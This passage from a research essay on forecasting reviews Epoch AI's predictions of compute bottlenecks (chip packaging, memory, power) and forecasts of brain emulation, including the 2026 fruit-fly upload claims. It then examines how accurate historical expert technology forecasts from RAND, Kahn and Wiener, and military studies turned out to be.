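The evidence on chips supports much of what Epoch AI forecast. Its 2024 report named advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the constraints, and said that processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, probably wouldn't be one. Epoch AI later estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. The packaging figure is the stronger evidence because it compares use with capacity. The memory figure compares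 purchases with total sales, so it doesn't show that manufacturers were unable to make more. But Epoch AI also describes dies, like packaging and memory, as in tight supply since 2023.

Chip packaging capacity grew faster than projected. In 2024 Epoch cited a projection that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would be able to package 33,000 to 35,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month by the end of that year, and then expand by 60% a year. That implies about 55,000 a month by the end of 2025. Later estimates put actual capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Buyers still used nearly all of the capacity.

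Memory may now be a tighter constraint than packaging. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. This is only indirect evidence of scarcity, since newer chips also carry more memory.

The prediction about power is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an Epoch paper from April 2025, which projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW by June 2030. Epoch thought developers could probably obtain the chips and the money, so power was again the likely obstacle. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were all becoming tighter constraints in the United States. In an article by LongPort, an investor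 news service, the industry analyst Patel argues instead that power and data centres are expanding and that the main limit is moving back to chip manufacturing, which has the longest supply chain.

Neither limit seems to have stopped the trend by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running summary of its measurements, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Training runs had also been getting about 20% longer each year. If both trends continued and developers used the whole of the largest site for a single run, the computation in that run would grow about 3.9 times a year, almost exactly the old rate. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. This is within the range of 1.9 to 2.9 implied by Epoch's 2024 assumptions about chip numbers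 and performance, so that part of the forecast is on course.

| Forecast | Was the limit on the list? | Was it ranked rightly? | Was the timing right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, ranked first | Yes | Uncertain; packaging and memory seem to have been tighter in 2025 | Too early to tell, since the forecast is for 2030 |
| Chips, ranked second | Yes, including the right components | Perhaps too low | Growth so far is within the forecast range |
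| High-quality text, 2022 | Yes | Too high; it was to become the main limit if trends continued | No, too early |
| Public text, 2024 | Yes | No evidence yet that it is tighter than power or chips | Too early to tell |
| Latency, ranked last | Yes | No evidence against it | Too early to tell |

Epoch ranked power as the top constraint for 2030, not as the first to cause shortages, so the packaging and memory shortages of 2025 do not refute its ranking.

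The list of four was also incomplete, since Epoch left open whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds longer lead times as another possible limit. Developers once rented a modest number of chips, but they now have to build data centres and expand factories. The longer these projects take, the fewer chances investors have to see results before committing more money.

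Running existing models also uses computing that could go to training new ones. The 2024 report assumed that training would get 80% of the largest company's AI computing, but Epoch AI later described AI power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and running models. If training gets a third instead, the power available for a single run falls from 8 GW to 3.3 GW, enough for about $1.1\times10^{29}$ FLOP. The chip estimate uses the same share, so the error affects both estimates and doesn't change whether power or chips is the tighter limit.

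### How a correct warning can make itself false

Buyers who expect a shortage pay more and order earlier. Suppliers then expand, and engineers look for ways to manage without the scarce input. If the response is large enough, the predicted bottleneck never occurs, and the warning looks wrong. At the midpoints in the first table, 3.5 times as much power would support a training run as large as the chip supply allows. More power than that would not allow a larger run until chip production also grew.

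Companies have responded to the packaging limit both by adding capacity and by looking for ways around it. TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years. Parekh notes in *AI*, a technology newsletter, that some chip start-ups avoid designs that need TSMC's process. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that Google and Amazon are evaluating a rival method from Intel, which uses less silicon because it joins chips with small silicon bridges.

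Replacing a scarce resource often shifts the shortage to another. Synthetic data could replace scarce text, but Epoch estimated that generating it might take as much computing as the training itself, so a developer would need roughly twice the computing, and therefore more chips and power. Similarly, a company that can't get enough power in one place can spread a training run across several regions. Epoch thought this could raise the available power from at most 5 GW on one campus to as much as 45 GW, but the sites would need very fast connections between them.

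Some failed warnings were simply mistaken and can't be excused this way. The web pages that extended the supply of high-quality text already existed in 2022, but the forecasters had underestimated how useful they were. Packaging is a better example of a real limit that people worked to relieve, because manufacturers had to build capacity and buyers still used almost all of it. Even there, the published forecast probably didn't prompt the expansion, since TSMC was already adding capacity when Epoch wrote its report and saw the shortage in its own order books.

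Forecasters can make such warnings easier to score by stating what response they assume. Epoch AI stated that its range for power assumes supply will grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expect. It added that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power with three to five years' notice. If a training run in 2030 exceeds the range, an observer can check whether the estimate was wrong or somebody built the power stations. For data, Epoch AI went further and predicted the response itself. It expected spending on new sources and methods to rise as text became scarce, and these efforts to succeed.

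A shortage lasts longer when spending is slow to increase supply. Epoch identified power and chips as the two tightest limits and called power the more malleable, because many companies can build power stations but only a few can make advanced chips. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines typically take about ten. A surge of investment could therefore end a shortage of generating capacity but leave developers waiting for transmission lines. Some prerequisites for brain emulation, such as the automatic identification of cell types, lack such investors, so a correct warning about one of them could stay correct for decades.

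## How have forecasts of brain emulation fared?

Most forecasts of human brain emulation are for dates still decades away. The few whose dates have passed were all too early, since nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so they are mainly useful for showing which parts of the work the forecasters misjudged.

### Dates that have passed

At a TED conference in July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, which Markram had helped found to pursue that goal. The project ran until 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and a computing platform for neuroscientists, but no working simulation of a human brain.

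How far off Markram's forecast was depends on what counts as a simulated brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It took 14,000 graphics processors about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. But the team guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has. Markram's forecast came true five years late if matching the number of neurons is enough, but it was at least seven years too early if the model has to work as a brain does.

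Forecasts for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 300 neurons, have failed too. In 2011, the programmer Jeff Kaufman expected somebody to upload a worm by around 2021, and he later revised this forecast. OpenWorm, a community project to simulate the whole animal, also began in 2011. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its simulated worm can crawl but cannot yet learn or follow a chemical trail. Signals in the simulation travel from the neurons to the body but not back. Researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm had to borrow other values from different species. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), takes in signals from its surroundings and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, but it can't learn either because the strength of its synapses never changes.

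At least one set of hardware dates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap has done better. They estimated that a model that tracks only which neurons fire needs about $10^{18}$ operations a second. They projected that a machine that fast would cost $1 million in 2019 on the faster of their two price trends, and in 2042 on the slower one. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs $6.7\times10^{13}$ operations a second of the kind that brain simulations use. At $30,000 a chip, the machine would need 15,000 chips and cost $450 million, so the faster trend was wrong by a factor of several hundred. On the slower trend, $450 million would buy the machine in about 2025, which is roughly when it became possible.

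So the roadmap's best-supported forecast was also its most accurate, as its authors had expected. But a simulation needs more than raw speed. The Fudan simulation ran slowly mainly because its processors spent their time waiting for messages from one another.

### What exists in each animal

In a September 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues assessed recording, mapping and modelling in five species. The table gives the most advanced work on each species, with the Fudan simulation added for humans.

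| | Recording living neurons | Mapping the wiring | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About half the neurons, for minutes at a time | About ten complete connectomes | Crawling and simple responses to surroundings |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80% of the brain | Several whole brains scanned, with checking under way | Separate circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Whole-brain models that predict activity during feeding and grooming |
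| Mouse | Up to a million neurons, about 1% of the brain | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | The full number of neurons, with guessed wiring |

Nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The recordings that cover the most neurons are usually too slow to detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal.

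The worm is the best test of which prerequisite comes last, because two of the three in Sandberg's model, the wiring diagram and the computing power, have been available for decades. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and according to Schons, a single computer chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Forty years later, researchers still lack the third prerequisite, knowledge of how the worm's neurons behave.

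The wiring diagram contained less of that knowledge than researchers had hoped. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Another group identified 461 pairings between such chemicals and their receptors, and a model built only from the wiring would leave out this chemical signaling.

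Schons thinks critics of brain emulation overemphasize the worm. Its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow, and its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, so recording from it can be harder than recording from a larger animal. This is a fair objection to treating the worm as the easy case, but it also supports the idea that recording is the obstacle. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so some of the delay may reflect a lack of effort.

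### Did somebody upload a fly in 2026?

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced on X that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* explains that the company connected a wiring diagram with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body in a physics simulator. The model neurons came from a 2024 study led from Berkeley, in which researchers fed simulated sugar signals into digital taste neurons and found that the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But most of the virtual brain was silent, and the model covered only feeding and grooming.

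Eon's new step was to add a body, and this is where the evidence is weakest. The virtual fly can flap its wings but can't fly. Andregg told Mindplex in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that his team couldn't trace the neurons that drive the muscles, because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Instead, the team took brain activity known to precede certain movements and linked it to the virtual body. The engineers therefore chose the links between brain and movement, which an emulation should copy from the animal.

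Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Andregg had also claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) relays The Verge's interviews with two neuroscientists: Shahab Bakhtiari, who said the company's post was not enough to validate its claims, and Alexander Bates, who had expected a detailed account of the whole method. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

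More fly demonstrations followed in September 2026, after researchers released a wiring diagram of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Hobbyists connected the diagram to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several of these projects and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the projects had no complete loop from sensation to movement. In the best-known one, a virtual fly hits blocks in time to music, but the program had been trained on a single song and hardly used what the fly saw.

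Convincing behaviour can come from the software around a connectome rather than the connectome itself. One could check by scrambling the connections and rerunning the demonstration. If the fly still hits the blocks, the wiring didn't cause the behaviour. A connectome joined to a body is still a useful tool for experiments, but a forecaster who had predicted a fly emulation by 2026 could not fairly claim to have been right.

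### What is holding the field back?

Until recently, mapping looked like a serious candidate for the bottleneck. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Schons gives the figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, in which people correct the work of the software that traces neurons through the images. The project would take up to 17 years. Proofreading made up at least 95% of the cost because a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours to correct.

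In May 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of checked neurons to reject joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons says it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the proofreading cost in the Wellcome estimate to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. The research organisation E11 Bio takes another approach, labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart by colour. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions.

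Few forecasters could have predicted this from past trends. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent small animals, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, an 80-fold fall would take more than thirty years, so a forecaster in 2023 would have expected it in the 2050s. The comparison is rough because neurons differ between species and nobody has yet used PATHFINDER on a whole mouse brain. Still, it shows that a single invention can change the apparent order of the prerequisites within two years.

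Recording has improved too, but it has much further to go. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The largest recordings now sample a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Schons estimates that whole-brain recording would require 200 samples per neuron per second. That is 700 times the data rate of the largest current recordings for a mouse, and about 860,000 times for a human. If the growth since 2008 continued, recordings would reach the mouse target in about 2050 and the human target in about 2075. These dates are probably optimistic, because light scatters in tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

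Researchers might not have to record every neuron in a living brain if they could learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. They could then work from preserved tissue, which can be scanned slowly and in as much detail as necessary. Nobody has yet shown that inference works, and Schons calls the approach surprisingly underexplored. Its supporters would first need datasets that combine a full connectome with extensive recordings from the same small animal, and these are very rare. The most advanced is for a zebrafish larva, in which researchers recorded 70,000 neurons before scanning the brain.

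Researchers also have a limited understanding of learning. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, they understand how a neuron responds over milliseconds much better than how its connections change over hours and days. Scanning destroys the tissue, so they can't scan the same synapse twice to see how it changed. The post suggests growing neurons in dishes and measuring them at different times. It isn't known how many measurements are necessary, but the post estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

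All this is evidence against hardware as the bottleneck, although hardware was the last requirement to be met in just over half the scenarios in the main version of Sandberg's 2014 model. The computing requirement has also fallen. The post's reference model divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and needs $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations a second, about 700 times fewer than the roadmap's figure for a detailed electrical model. The post estimates that, with some savings in the calculation, 10,000 to 40,000 H100s could run one emulation in real time, with the number depending mainly on how much memory each chip has. At $30,000 a chip, they would cost $300 million to $1.2 billion. The largest budget in Sandberg's model was $1 billion, which would cover most of that range today. But a project with that budget would still have no brain scan to work from, and no reliable way to turn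 a scan into a model.

Eth and colleagues came closer in the same year with their doubts about probes for living brains. Hardware could still be the last prerequisite to arrive. Nobody yet knows which details matter, and if a faithful model has to track chemistry inside each neuron, it would need roughly a thousand times more computing than the roadmap's electrical model. Knowledge gained from small animals may also transfer to larger ones, while the demand for computing grows with every neuron. The evidence favours neuroscience as the last prerequisite, but it comes mostly from brains that an ordinary computer can already handle.

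### What do people forecast now?

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the largest survey, of 312 neuroscientists in 2024. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that the two behave indistinguishably. For a worm, a mouse and a human, respondents gave the years by which they thought an emulation had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

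| Forecast | Who made it | Worm | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 finished the survey | 2045 (2035 to 2055) | 2065 (2045 to 2095) | 2125 (2075 to 2200) |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 173 forecasters | | | November 2073 (2042 to 2207) |
| Schons, 2026 | One researcher | | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

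The ranges are not comparable because the neuroscientists' run from the median year given for a 10% chance to the median year given for a 90% chance, while those from Metaculus, a forecasting website, cover only the middle half of the probability. The Metaculus forecasters are therefore far less certain than the neuroscientists appear to be. Their forecast also has a much wider spread than Sandberg's model, with a middle half covering 165 years rather than 27.

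The central dates also differ widely. The typical neuroscientist gives a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, while Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) puts the chance by then above 50%. The neuroscientists and Schons disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so his first human emulation would be a generic brain without any particular person's memories. He also calls his dates optimistic and makes them conditional on success with a smaller brain first.

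The survey's format probably affected the answers. Respondents had to choose from a list of years that goes up in tens to 2095 and then jumps to 2125, 2150 and 2200. A neuroscientist who expected emulation in 2110 could not choose that year, so the median of 2125 could represent a date ten or fifteen years away. The list also included "never", so doubters pushed the median later, whereas Sandberg's median assumes that emulation arrives.

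Even allowing for this, the gaps between species are odd. A mouse has more than 200,000 times as many neurons as a worm, yet the neuroscientists expect a mouse emulation only 20 years after a worm emulation. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, and they expect a human emulation to take another 60 years. Computing costs can't easily explain the 60-year gap, because the 2008 roadmap put the hardware for a mouse only 11 to 19 years ahead of the hardware for a human. Respondents may have been thinking of how hard it is to experiment on people, or they may have just picked a near date for the worm and a distant one for the human.

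Kaufman thought in 2011 that emulating the worm was about ten years away, while the neuroscientists in 2024 thought it was about 21 years away. These forecasts came from different people, but it is a bad sign that the expected wait roughly doubled after more than a decade of work.

### Who answers these surveys?

People who already believe in a technology are more likely to work on it, answer questions about it and publish a date for it. Markram was seeking support for his own programme when he promised a brain within ten years, and Eon is a young company that needs investors. Public predictions are therefore weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general expect.

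Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues partly avoided this problem. Their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to accept, and they paid respondents $20 or $75. But only about 8% of the people they reached replied. Most respondents came from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, whose attendees may be more hopeful about modelling brains than other neuroscientists, or more aware of how hard it is.

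A smaller survey gives an idea of how much selection can matter. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) questioned 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, assuming their organisations survive long enough. The neuroscientists were asked a related question, whether an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions could yield an emulation, and their median estimate was 40%. Real patients often reach the preservation team late, with damaged brains, so the practitioners gave the higher figure for what seems the harder case. The wording explains some of the difference, since the practitioners were asked about reviving even a single patient. But McKenzie and colleagues also warn that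 people who join the field tend to be optimistic about it, and that some have a financial interest in it.

The neuroscientists' figure rose from 40% to 62% if researchers could also record from the animal's brain before preserving it, which suggests that they doubt whether structure alone is enough.

Surveys about AI are even less informative about when emulation will arrive. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters which kind of computer system would be the first to have experiences. The median probability was 15% for a brain simulation and 50% for a machine-learning system. The Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) stood at 1% in October 2025. Both forecasts are about which technology comes first, so the probabilities for emulation could be low because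 emulation is slow or because AI is fast. Many of the survey's respondents work on AI or digital minds, and Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are plausible or important.

Small groups of forecasters can also contradict one another. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021) appeared beside two questions about the worm. In one, 115 forecasters gave a 33% chance that somebody will upload a worm before 2030 to the satisfaction of leading computational neuroscientists. In the other, ten forecasters gave only a 25% chance that a model will reproduce all the worm's behaviour with 90% accuracy by 2044, with a median date of 2063. The second standard may be stricter, but an upload that satisfied leading neuroscientists would presumably have to reproduce most of what a worm does.

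### Forecasts that come due soon

Several dated forecasts about smaller brains will be ready to score within the next decade.

| Due | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A complete connectome of the zebrafish larva with recorded activity | The team behind it, according to Schons |
| 2028 | A scan of about a thirtieth of a mouse brain | The US National Institutes of Health, according to Schons |
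| 2028 | An emulated mouse brain | Eon Systems, according to The Decoder |
| Before 2030 | An uploaded worm (33% chance) | Metaculus |
| 2029 to 2034 | An accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's | Schons |
| June 2031 | A published connectome of roughly the size a whole mouse brain would need (58% chance) | Metaculus |

The mapping forecasts will probably be the most accurate, because mapping has the clearest method and has recently become much cheaper. The results of the worm and fly forecasts will be better evidence of when human emulation will arrive, since wiring maps and powerful enough computers already exist for both animals. If those forecasts fail, it will probably be because researchers still don't know enough about how neurons behave.

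## How accurate have expert forecasts of other technologies been?

Researchers who have checked old technology forecasts against events report that between 14% and 81% of them were right. Much of this range comes from researchers defining success differently and some of them choosing easier forecasts to check. In several studies, though, forecasters did much better on computers and communication than on most other technologies.

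### The RAND forecasts of 1964

A *Delphi survey* asks a panel of experts the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers anonymously share the group's answers and the reasons for the extreme ones, so that nobody can win the argument through status or eloquence. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the first well-known example in 1964 at RAND, an American research institute. Its experts predicted when scientific and technical breakthroughs would happen, decades ahead.

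Mullins (2018) checked 61 of these forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy. A forecast counted as right if its error was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1964 for 1984 was right if the event happened within six years of 1984, between 1978 and 1990. Eleven of the 61 forecasts (18%) were right.

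For comparison, Mullins estimated that a random guess would pass 21% of the time if an event were equally likely in any of 59 years. Forecasts from expert panels, nearly all of them Gordon and Helmer's, passed 17% of the time after Mullins removed three extreme errors.

Mullins concludes that every forecasting method did better than guessing, but the statistical test doesn't support this for the experts. The test's starting assumption was that each method was at least as good as guessing, to be rejected only on strong evidence. Guessing would do as badly as the experts did about 30% of the time, which isn't strong evidence that they were worse. So the experts may have been no worse than guessers, but the test doesn't show that they were better.

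Some of the forecasts may have failed because of unclear wording. One 1964 forecast was that by 1984 the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", even though soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. The forecasters presumably had something else in mind, and Mullins suspected that her team had misread them, but nobody can now determine what they meant.

Delphi had critics inside RAND too. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaires. The poor score of the 1964 survey fits his criticism but doesn't prove it, since nobody asked a second group the same questions using a different method.

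### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

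Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to come true, partly because they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour. On that reading, they were very overconfident. If they gave each of the hundred a 92.5% chance, their average Brier score was about 0.47, whereas giving every item a 50% chance would have scored a better 0.25. "A great likelihood" could instead mean 65%, but they would still have been overconfident.

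Accuracy averaged 45% but varied widely between fields. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. Albright attributes this to trends that forecasters could extend, since the capabilities of computer and communication technologies were already rising steadily in 1967 and their costs were falling.

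But a steady trend is only useful if it lasts. The economist Kay points out that anyone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and drugs forward would have expected far more than happened. In electronics, the same method would have predicted too little. Forecasters in 1967 could see several impressive trends but had no sure way of knowing which one would continue.

Older forecasts were accurate at a similar overall rate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. People were also worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself.

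Forecasters who score themselves tend to report better results. The futurist Hines reports an accuracy of about 67% for his own forecasts and those of some colleagues, and says the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. These forecasters may have been better than Kahn and Wiener, but they were also free to interpret their own vague statements generously.

### Why do some studies find 14% and others 76%?

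The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two US Army research managers. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 that five authors had made between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, giving partial credit to those that were half right. The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts were at least half right.

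This is far above the 18% for Gordon and Helmer, but the test was easier in several ways. A forecast counted as correct if, by 2020, somebody in any country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. A forecast therefore passed even if the system arrived 15 years early. Under Mullins's rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would have failed if the system had arrived before about 2013.

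Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to assess and removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made". Some of the remaining forecasts were modest, such as one that a missile would be long-range, manoeuvrable and partly autonomous, which reasonably describes cruise missiles already in service in the 1990s. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody on their list had predicted.

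The lowest figure comes from an earlier project by Mullins's group. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied the same 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts were. In the 2018 study, however, Mullins found that 37% of the technology forecasts were right, though all of them were for at least ten years ahead. The two studies used the same rule and shared some researchers, so the difference probably comes from the documents they chose.

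| Forecasts | Number checked | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | 61 | 10 or more | Within 30% of the wait | 18% | Too late where the event happened, but most events didn't |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 | 33 | Judges agreed it had happened by 2000 | About 45% | Mostly too early |
| Fye and colleagues, long-range | Part of about 300 | 11 or more | Within 30% of the wait | 14% | Early and late equally often, over all waits |
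| Mullins, technology only | 128 | 10 or more | Within 30% of the wait | 37% | Early and late equally often, over all subjects |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Unknown, since early arrivals passed |

Kott and Perconti also describe a small study that, like their own, measured only whether developments occurred. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

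### Do experts know whether, but not when?

Fye and colleagues found that expert panels had produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while statistical methods were best at predicting the date. They concluded that experts are good at predicting whether something will occur and that trends are good for predicting when.

The 2018 data don't support the part of the claim about experts. Expert forecasts did worse on both questions than forecasts made by extending numerical trends. After Mullins removed the extreme errors, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (33%) were of events that had happened, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with 52 of the 78 trend forecasts (67%).

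But the expert forecasts in that study came almost entirely from the 1964 RAND survey, so it compares one survey with a handful of trend reports. The trend reports differed just as much from one another in accuracy. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had 19 of 28 forecasts right, and a United Nations report on agriculture had 2 of 10. Many of the other trend forecasts were about population, which changes slowly because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. The evidence that trends beat experts is suggestive, but it would be stronger if someone had used both methods on the same questions.

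### Are forecasts too early or too late?

Mullins's group reported in both studies that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. In the 2018 study, the expert forecasts even looked pessimistic, because the events happened an average of six years before the forecast date.

These averages leave out every event that hadn't happened, because it has no date to compare with the forecast. This excludes 39 of the expert panels' 58 forecasts. If those events still hadn't happened when Mullins checked decades later, the forecasts were too early. Including them would then make the group as a whole look optimistic rather than pessimistic, since at least two-thirds of its forecasts were too early. The same censoring problem affects brain emulation, but here it makes the forecasters look better than they were.

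Across all methods, 187 of 423 forecasts had no date of arrival. Some were forecasts that things like population shares would stay the same, and Mullins didn't look for a date when those failed. Still, the balance between early and late arrivals among the other 236 is weak evidence that forecasters were unbiased. Vague wording also weakens this evidence, because a loosely worded forecast can seem to have come true years before it was made.

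### Does accuracy fall with distance?

In the 2018 study, long-range forecasts apparently succeeded about as often as short-range ones. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20 years. These similar rates don't show that experts can date distant technologies as precisely as near ones, because the 30% rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A forecast for ten years ahead can miss by three years and still count as a success, while one for 30 years ahead can miss by nine.

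In Mullins's own model of guessing, a random guess would be right 12% of the time for a wait of ten years and 32% of the time for a wait of 30. Compared with guessing, forecasts ten years ahead did nearly three times as well, but those for more than 20 years ahead did only slightly better, so skill does seem to decline at longer ranges. However, Muehlhauser does not find this benchmark convincing, and its results depend on the assumption that events are spread evenly over 59 years.

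The rule has one advantage, which is that a success rate can be turned into a rough size of error. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and grow in proportion to the wait. If a share $h$ of forecasts falls within 30% of the wait, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{0.3 \times \text{wait}}{\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+h}{2}\right)}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the $\Phi$ used earlier, turning a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For the 37% of technology forecasts that were right, the standard deviation is about 0.6 of the wait, or 12 years on a 20-year forecast. For the expert panels, with 16% right when the extreme errors are included, it is about 1.5 times the wait, or 30 years. These happen to be close to the 10 and 30 years that Sandberg guessed for scanning and neuroscience in his model of brain emulation.

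Even with errors this large, forecasts give some information about the order in which technologies will arrive. If two prerequisites are forecast to arrive in 20 and 40 years and the errors are independent, the one forecast for 40 years will arrive last 76% of the time with the smaller error and 62% with the larger. The true chances could be higher, because part of the error in these studies is probably shared between forecasts. They could also be lower, because many of the checked forecasts came from fields with long records of data, which open research problems don't have.

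### What the hit rates leave out

Open Philanthropy commissioned the 2018 study to learn how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. After reading the study, Muehlhauser concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that past forecasting exercises had taught him little of value. He gave seven reasons, several of which apply to the percentages above.

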